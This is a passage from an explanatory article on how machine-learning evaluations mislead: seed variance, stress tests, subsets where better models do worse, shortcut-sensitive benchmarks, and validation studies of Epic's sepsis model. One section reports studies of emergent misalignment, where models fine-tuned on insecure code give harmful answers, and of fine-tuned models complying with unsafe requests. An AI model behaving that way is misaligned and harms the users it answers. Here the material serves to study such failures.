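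and any variance beyond this reflects real differences between the networks. After full training on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.149 points and luck predicted 0.145, which leaves a real spread of about 0.03. For 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Jordan estimated a real spread of 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. The shift made the seed matter over seven times as much, but a quarter of a point is still small. Pixelation seems to be an extreme case.

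### Retinal and skin photographs

D'Amour and colleagues also applied this protocol to two medical models, where the evidence was weaker but more practical. One model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times on images from four types of camera, changing only the random starting values. AUROC varied more between the ten models on 287 images from a fifth type of camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Smaller test sets give noisier scores, but the difference in spread was still statistically significant after accounting for this (one-sided p = 0.007).

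Two of the ten models also produced probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the fifth. If a clinic used the fifth camera, a predicted risk of 30% could correspond to different actual risks depending on the seed. The experiment covers only one unfamiliar camera, so it can't show how often this happens.

The ten copies of the skin-condition classifier seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. To see how much of this was noise, D'Amour and colleagues randomly shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the variation. Chance could easily explain the results for type II (437 cases, p = 0.29), type III (2,619 cases, p = 0.54) and type V (109 cases, p = 0.42). Only type IV had a low p-value (798 cases, p = 0.03). They describe these results as exploratory, and this caution is justified because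 four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴). The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125.

### Who decides which stress tests matter

D'Amour and colleagues want people who know the application to design its stress tests, and they prefer good methods for building such tests to a standard set of benchmarks. Their theory shows why the choice of test matters. For a simplified type of neural network, they prove that a tester can find a small shift in the inputs that sharply raises one trained network's error, to about three times its normal level in their calculations, but hardly affects networks with other random starting values. A tester could therefore probably find a failure in almost any model, so a spread in scores between seeds is no reason for concern until someone can say which requirement the test represents.

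Pixelation matters for a cheap security camera but hardly for a studio catalogue. The relevance of the kidney model's stress test is less obvious. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in patients' records and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts for models that had previously scored about the same. Whether this is a defect depends on how likely the hospital's testing routine is to change, which its staff can judge better than the developer. A developer who chooses the stress tests after seeing the results can also leave out the ones the model fails.

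One stress test can rarely substitute for another, so a set of stress tests covers only the requirements that somebody thought to include. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model BERT on a large body of text, then fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test, but their scores on most pairs of stress tests were only weakly correlated. For example, models that did well on spelling errors were no better than the rest at sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer.

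### Whether large language models still vary

BERT's largest version is tiny by current standards, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models' average scores are now fairly stable across seeds, but that their individual answers and their behaviour outside the training task are less stable.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the fifty runs. But on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about κ = 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Using some of the same models, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found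 that predictions from different seeds grew more alike late in training for larger models, but not for the smallest. On rare words, predictions differed more between seeds at the end of training than at the start. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, but a range of 1.6 points on a grammar test.

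A network may learn some abilities well or barely at all, depending on its random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, so an average would have described few of the networks. They also randomised the top layers of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version never learned to give a valid answer and scored near zero, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher.

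The evidence for much larger models comes from fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned twelve open models with two seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, lost 2.06 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed, which was statistically significant, and 0.99 with the other, which was not. That does not prove that the two seeds differ, and two runs are too few to show how widely results vary across seeds.

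Differences within a single run were clearer. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had learned 93% of the insecure-code task and showed no significant misalignment. By the end of training, at about step 40, it was strongly misaligned. A test of the coding task alone would have shown little difference between the two versions.

Safety can also vary with the random seed used in harmless fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generates answers.

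Other results show less variation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment mostly followed how well the model had fitted its training data, and the learning schedule made little difference. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most about half a point across three training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. But those models were trained and tested on writing code, and underspecified models should agree on a test that resembles their training.

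### When fifty training runs cost too much

D'Amour and colleagues point out that a stress-test result describes a single trained model. A team that plans to use one particular model can stress-test that model and repeat the tests whenever it retrains. Only claims about a training method, such as "this method produces models that tolerate blur", need results from several training runs.

Three runs are enough to detect a very large spread in stress-test scores. Suppose a team compares the variance of the stress-test scores with that of the held-out scores, using a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Assume the scores are independent and follow bell curves. If the true standard deviations are 2.4 and 0.11 points, as for pixelated images, the team will detect the difference with three runs about 96% of the time. If the stress-test spread is only twice the held-out spread, the chance falls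 to 17%. The team could also miss an all-or-nothing failure. If one run in five fails, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or 51%.

Comparing two training methods takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in average score at the 5% level, a team needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of 5 points in its own reinforcement-learning runs. At that level, a 5-point improvement needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point improvement needs 99.

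Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute but misses variation from the earlier stages. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, had similar held-out accuracy, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of one pretraining run on three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, though one of the ten tasks varied by 0.9. Because the three models shared 90% of their training, full runs could vary more.

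Copies of a model saved late in a single run, called checkpoints, require no extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters and found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs with different starting values (R² = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). Checkpoints can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks. But the two kinds of variation may differ in size, and *What Broke & Why* warns against using one for the other when calculating how many seeds a comparison needs. If a run has failed to learn an all-or-nothing ability, its late checkpoints may all agree even though another seed would have succeeded.

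A team that can train only a few models may learn more by varying the training data and settings as well as the seed. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models that differed in both training data and settings came close to reproducing the disagreement among roughly 2 million models. That experiment used tabular data, and large neural networks may behave differently.

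## When a good average conceals subsets on which better models do worse

Held-out scores were little help in choosing among fifty copies of ResNet-50, but they are a much better guide to performance on new data when models differ widely in quality. Even then, the ranking reverses on some subsets of the new data, including some large ones. By 2021 the evidence for the overall pattern was strong enough to suggest that a developer could simply choose the model with the best held-out score, and later work found the subsets on which that model does worse.

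### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, so the models might have become tuned to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave crowdworkers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

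Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the one-point margin of error for 10,000 images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

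A model that was 10 points better than another on the old test was about 11 points better on the new one. Recent models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, whereas they should have lost the most if their gains had come from tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

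### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in larger shifts, such as satellite photographs from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and found that many of the results followed

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b,

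where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This spreads out high accuracies, which would otherwise bunch up near 100%. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on the old data would score 69% on the new data, and one with 97.7% would score 93%.

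The fit was very close for the rebuilt ImageNet test (R² = 0.996 over 219 models) and the satellite photographs (R² = 0.984 over 162). As long as the slope a is positive, a model that scores higher on P also scores higher on Q. A developer could then use the held-out test to choose between models, even though it overstated how well all of them would do. The pattern also suggested that shortcuts rarely did much harm in practice, because the line would have sloped downwards if the better models had got their scores from shortcuts that fail on Q.

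Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports downward slopes, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. These slopes appeared on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such slopes because of the models those studies included. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each network for different lengths of time. Among versions of the same network, those with higher accuracy on held-out images from the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at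 the new hospital. The downward slope disappeared when they plotted only the longest-trained versions, with all the networks on one chart.

### How an average can rise while a subset gets worse

Suppose a model is right on 92% of common cases, which make up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the rare cases that make up the rest. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.4%.

The average is less than three points below the score on common cases, even though most answers in the rare group are wrong. Suppose a second model scores 94% on the common cases and 30% on the rare ones. Its average is 90.8%, so it ranks above the first model despite doing worse on the rare cases. An alarm threshold on the rare group's score could catch this, but a threshold on the average probably would not.

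Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found this kind of trade-off in real models. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group supplied, for example, 90% of the training data and another the rest, then tested them on equal numbers from both. Where the training data contained a shortcut, accuracy on the small group plotted against accuracy on the large group formed a curve, and along part of it, models that did better on the large group consistently did worse on the small one. If a model gains 4 points on the large group and loses 10 on the small one, its accuracy on held-out data with the same 90/10 mix rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points, while its accuracy on the balanced test falls by 3 points.

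Shortcuts of this kind also distort accuracy estimates made without labels. Liang and colleagues found that estimates based on agreement between models were systematically too high when the data contained a shortcut. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many label-free methods and reports that they fail when the groups in the data carry strong shortcuts. It also tests them on a set of sketches and other pictures split by category, which creates groups without a strong shortcut. In that test, five of the methods worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance.

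Scoring each group separately on the old data may not show how the worst group will fare after a shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies datasets that combine several sources, each with its own proportion of positive labels, and then changes those proportions. Over five random seeds, worst-group accuracy under the old proportions did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy under the new ones. Five runs are too few to rule out a relation, but the result is a reason to measure worst-group accuracy again after a shift.

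### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

Often nobody has recorded which groups the data contain. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that looks for subsets of new data on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. It needs correct labels for the new data but no information about groups.

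For each dataset, Salaudeen and colleagues first trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the old data, varying the network type, starting values and training settings. They measured each model's held-out accuracy, then ran the model on every item in the new data and recorded a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each mistake.

Next, they chose a subset size S and gave every new item a weight between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the provisional subset is the weighted average of its ones and zeros. An optimisation program then adjusted the weights in small steps to minimise

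correlation(held-out accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly it does so. Suppose three models have held-out accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. An image that only the two less accurate models classify correctly lowers the correlation, so its weight tends to rise, while an image that only the two more accurate models classify correctly raises the correlation, so its weight tends to fall. By the end, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the items with the highest weights form the subset.

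With tens of thousands of images to choose from, the search could simply collect those that the stronger models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the result, and the last 20% to calculate the correlation they report. The first group's accidental mistakes should not recur in the last group, so a correlation that stays negative there is not just luck. But a random split can put closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in different groups. When Salaudeen and colleagues kept each family of networks within one group, the negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear.

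They also compared each OODSelect subset with two others of the same size. One contained random images, and its correlation was usually strongly positive, as in the full dataset, so a smaller test set does not by itself reverse the ranking. The other contained the images that the most models misclassified. Its correlation was often near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than pick out difficult images.

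The comparison with difficult images is less conclusive than the one with random images. The correlation was exactly zero for many of the smallest sets of difficult images, probably because every model got every image wrong, so the scores didn't vary. Some larger sets had moderately negative correlations, from −0.30 to −0.44 for the 2,500 to 10,000 hardest chest X-rays. Difficulty might therefore explain part of the reversal on the X-rays, but OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes had correlations of −0.95 or lower.

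### Which datasets contained a reversal

Salaudeen and colleagues trained models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection from a different institution. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 on a subset of about three quarters of them. The table compares these results with those for three other datasets. The last column gives the rank correlation, which a few extreme scores cannot dominate.

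| New data | Size of subset | Correlation on all data | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.86 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Animals at a new wildlife camera | 1,000 of 6,122 (16%) | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

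The result for online comments is the clearest of the four. The size of the X-ray reversal is less certain, because an appendix gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for a subset of the same size. For the 1,000 wildlife images, the rank correlation of −0.22 has a standard error of 0.18, so a few unusual models may account for much of the −0.77 correlation. A subset of 1,500 images gives better evidence, with a correlation of −0.40 and a rank correlation of −0.54. On PACS, the rank correlation stayed positive even in the small subset, so there is little sign of a real reversal.

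The size of a subset can overstate how many images better models do worse on. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, describes the results as showing that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. But a negative correlation shows only that models with higher held-out scores tend to have lower average scores on the subset, and a minority of the images can be enough to cause this. For example, if better models do worse on 10,000 images and all models do equally well on another 45,000, the models rank in the same order on all 55,000 images as on the first 10,000.

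A correlation also does not show how large the differences in accuracy are. If one model beats another by 10 points on 23% of the images and loses by 1 point on the remaining 77%, it is still ahead overall by 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 ≈ 1.5 points. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model would need the accuracies as well as the correlation.

### What the subsets contain

In the wildlife data, the images that OODSelect left out, such as daylight photographs with a bobcat in the centre, resembled the training data. The images it selected included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. A tester could name these conditions and look for them elsewhere.

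The X-ray subset differed from the full collection in the patients' sex and race, in how many images showed medical devices, and in some diagnoses. One category of pleural abnormality, which affects the lining around the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection. The share of images without any finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so a change in the proportion of healthy patients does not explain the reversal. According to Jarvis, models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

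For datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the training images. The descriptions were unreliable. Those for one dataset of everyday objects, such as cars, chairs and dogs, included "x-ray or radiographic". Features that mislead a classifier may also be invisible to people, in which case no description would help.

Looking for unusual images is not a good substitute for OODSelect. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images that a separate network placed farthest from the training data, the correlation often stayed positive. Distance measures how unfamiliar an image looks, but a shortcut can fail on an ordinary-looking image, such as a waterbird in front of land.

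### Whether any search would find a bad subset

A search for bad subsets in a large dataset can turn up some by chance. Checking them on a separate group of models addresses this problem, but it does not rule out a lasting fault in the images, such as a wrong label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", better models will more often answer "cat" and be marked wrong. This will happen with both the models used for the search and those used for the check.

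Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Deconstructing Distributions* when they built CIFAR-10-Neg, an earlier dataset on which better models do worse. They started with images from another collection that uses CIFAR-10's classes. To remove mislabelled and ambiguous images, they ran a version of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, and discarded any image it misclassified. From the rest, they selected the 100 images in each class on which accuracy fell most as ResNet-18 models improved. As standard models went from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The pattern also held for DenseNet-121, a type of network they had not used to select the images.

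Better models can also do worse on an image for reasons other than a shortcut. Kaplun and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, which draws them away from the expected answer, "Dalmatian". Their worse performance here reflects an ambiguous test image more than a fault in the models.

Some evidence suggests that bad labels are not the main explanation for OODSelect's results. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on images and text, with no training specific to these tasks. The models that did better on the old data also did better on the selected subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, better models of this kind should have lost accuracy on them too. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the models may have seen these public datasets during training,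 so the result does not show that the models avoid shortcuts.

The most useful check would be to test the same explanation on new images. OODSelect keeps some models out of the search, but it computes the final correlation on the images the search selected. If infrared pictures caused the reversal at the wildlife camera, better models should also do worse on infrared pictures from another camera. Until someone runs such a test, a subset found by a search is a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how the models will perform on future cases. The method also requires hundreds of trained models, so a small team would struggle to use it without released subsets like those Salaudeen and colleagues provide.

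### Whether new test sets expose known shortcuts

A test on new data can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well there. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular benchmarks for distribution shift don't meet this condition. If shortcuts work just as well on a benchmark's new data, accuracy on the line shows that the benchmark is too easy in this respect, but does not show whether the models are robust.

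In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this for models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions that are answered by picking out words from a passage. Earlier work had identified several shortcuts for this task, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

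They ranked the models by their average reliance on the five shortcuts and compared this ranking with those from five other question-answering datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
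| TriviaQA | 0.81 | about 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | about 88% |
| SQuAD's own held-out test | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | about 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | about 55% |

Three of the new datasets ranked models by shortcut reliance slightly better than the ordinary held-out test did, but the comparison covers only five popular models and a few that Štefánik and colleagues trained, so the differences may be chance. The low scores of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are harder to attribute to chance, and NaturalQuestions ranks the models hardly better than a coin toss would. A dataset that ranks models well overall can also misrank the top ones, and teams usually choose among those. Choosing the highest scorer on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could give a team a model that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best available one.

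Part of the explanation is that different datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of network on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was about 3% after training on SQuAD, NewsQA, AdversarialQA or NaturalQuestions, but 15% for TriviaQA and 16% for SearchQA. Relying on a shared shortcut can raise a model's score on the new dataset. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA encouraged shortcuts in training and was still the best test for them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly test whether a model can handle their unusual text formats.

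A team that already knows of a shortcut can test for it by splitting its existing test set in the same way, without collecting a new one. But few shortcuts are known. Even for question answering, where shortcuts are unusually well documented, Štefánik and colleagues found only seven candidates in earlier work, and only five of them had a significant effect on most of the models.

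## A sepsis model that hospitals tested for themselves

A model that predicts illness from hospital records can learn to rely on what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders soon appear in the patient's record. A model that uses them can then report a high risk without detecting anything the doctor missed. Research at the University of Michigan suggests that this was part of the problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using by 2021.

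### How an alert reaches staff

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so hospitals want to find patients before the illness is obvious. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-record software, released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model adds up weighted entries from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on records from three health systems.

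The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments in Houston used the score. If a patient's score had reached 6, a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. Hospitals choose their own threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

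Staff were unlikely to notice that such a model was failing. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears, and a doctor who makes the diagnosis unaided has no reason to look up the score. An alert for a patient with sepsis looks correct even if the doctor has already started treatment. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, describes another evaluation, in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

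False alarms are easier to see, but staff were used to them. Aquino reports that the previous alert system at Saint Louis University Hospital went off for nearly every arriving patient, so a model that flagged fewer people could seem like an improvement. CAP Today describes hospital staff who tracked how often the Epic alert fired and how often someone responded within 30 minutes, while they were still collecting data on how well it predicted sepsis. Neither measurement counts missed patients. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, because the records needed to count missed patients already existed.

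### The 2021 study in Michigan

External validation means testing a model on data from outside the places where it was developed. Local validation means testing it on a hospital's own patients. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan's hospital did both, because Epic had not used Michigan's records to develop the model. They compared its scores with medical records from 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis based on government criteria and counting only scores from before the sepsis began.

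According to a summary by NHLBI, a US government health institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the condition) was 843/6,971 = 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model did better than chance, since it caught 33% of the cases by flagging 18% of patients, and flagging that many at random would have caught only 18%. But doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, which is one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

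Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the disagreement to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis and cannot learn from the cases they overlook. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not consider its analysis wrong.

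### Predictions made after treatment has begun

Suppose a patient with sepsis has scores of 2 and 5 before a doctor orders blood cultures, 8 and 11 between that order and when the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and 20 afterwards. Four patients without sepsis have highest scores of 1, 4, 7 and 12. If an evaluator counts every score, the highest for the patient with sepsis is 20, which is above all four of the others, so AUROC is 1.0. If the evaluator counts only scores from before the patient met the criteria, the highest is 11, which is above three of the four, so AUROC is 0.75. If the evaluator counts only scores from before the doctor's order, the highest is 5, which is above two of the four, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. An alert with a threshold of 6 would have fired only after the doctor ordered the cultures.

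Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used these three cut-offs to evaluate version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
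| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Changing the cut-off moved AUROC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Singh's. With the most lenient cut-off, the model did better in Michigan than Epic had reported. Differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data may have contributed to the gap, but the choice of cut-off alone could account for all of it.

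The last cut-off matters because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. It also leaves the model with less information, since patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the effect of having less information from that of relying on doctors' decisions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

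So a drop of about 9 points occurred even in a model that did not use doctors' orders as inputs, and the extra 6 points are the better evidence of a shortcut. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she and her colleagues suspect some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The comparison model's AUROC of 0.51 also suggests that predicting sepsis before any doctor suspects it is hard.

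The Houston study contains a similar contrast. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 550 involved sepsis that began within the next six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.7%. Counting sepsis at any time during the visit, including before the alert, raises the value to 31.4%.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records, which Epic calls localisation. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

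In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had localised it. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
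|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one score per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

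Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depended less on late predictions, since its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures.

A hospital could not safely copy another's threshold, because the same score can correspond to a different risk at a different hospital, as with the retinal model and its unfamiliar camera. Emory's threshold of 37 would flag fewer than 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, where the threshold has to be as low as 14.

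The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour without a complete blood count, so Epic advises discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model flagged 0.60 × 69.9% = 42% of Michigan's cases. The same calculation gives 54% for Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory could get much less from the model than its AUROC suggests.

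### Why a high AUROC allows many false alarms

Positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is, but AUROC does not, because it compares one patient who has sepsis with one who does not. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases (sensitivity) and did not flag 87.6% of other patients (specificity).

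The model therefore flagged 0.62 × 1,049 = 650 patients with sepsis. It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 patients without sepsis, which is about 3,830 people. Positive predictive value was 650/(650 + 3,830) = 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one. In general, if p is the share of patients with the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

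If half of the patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 83%. This effect appears in the four-system study. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than OHSU, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but misses more cases, and it may never make the alerts reliable. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that positive predictive value at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. A hospital can accept many false alarms if each leads to a quick check by a nurse, but they can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

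### One score per patient or one per prediction

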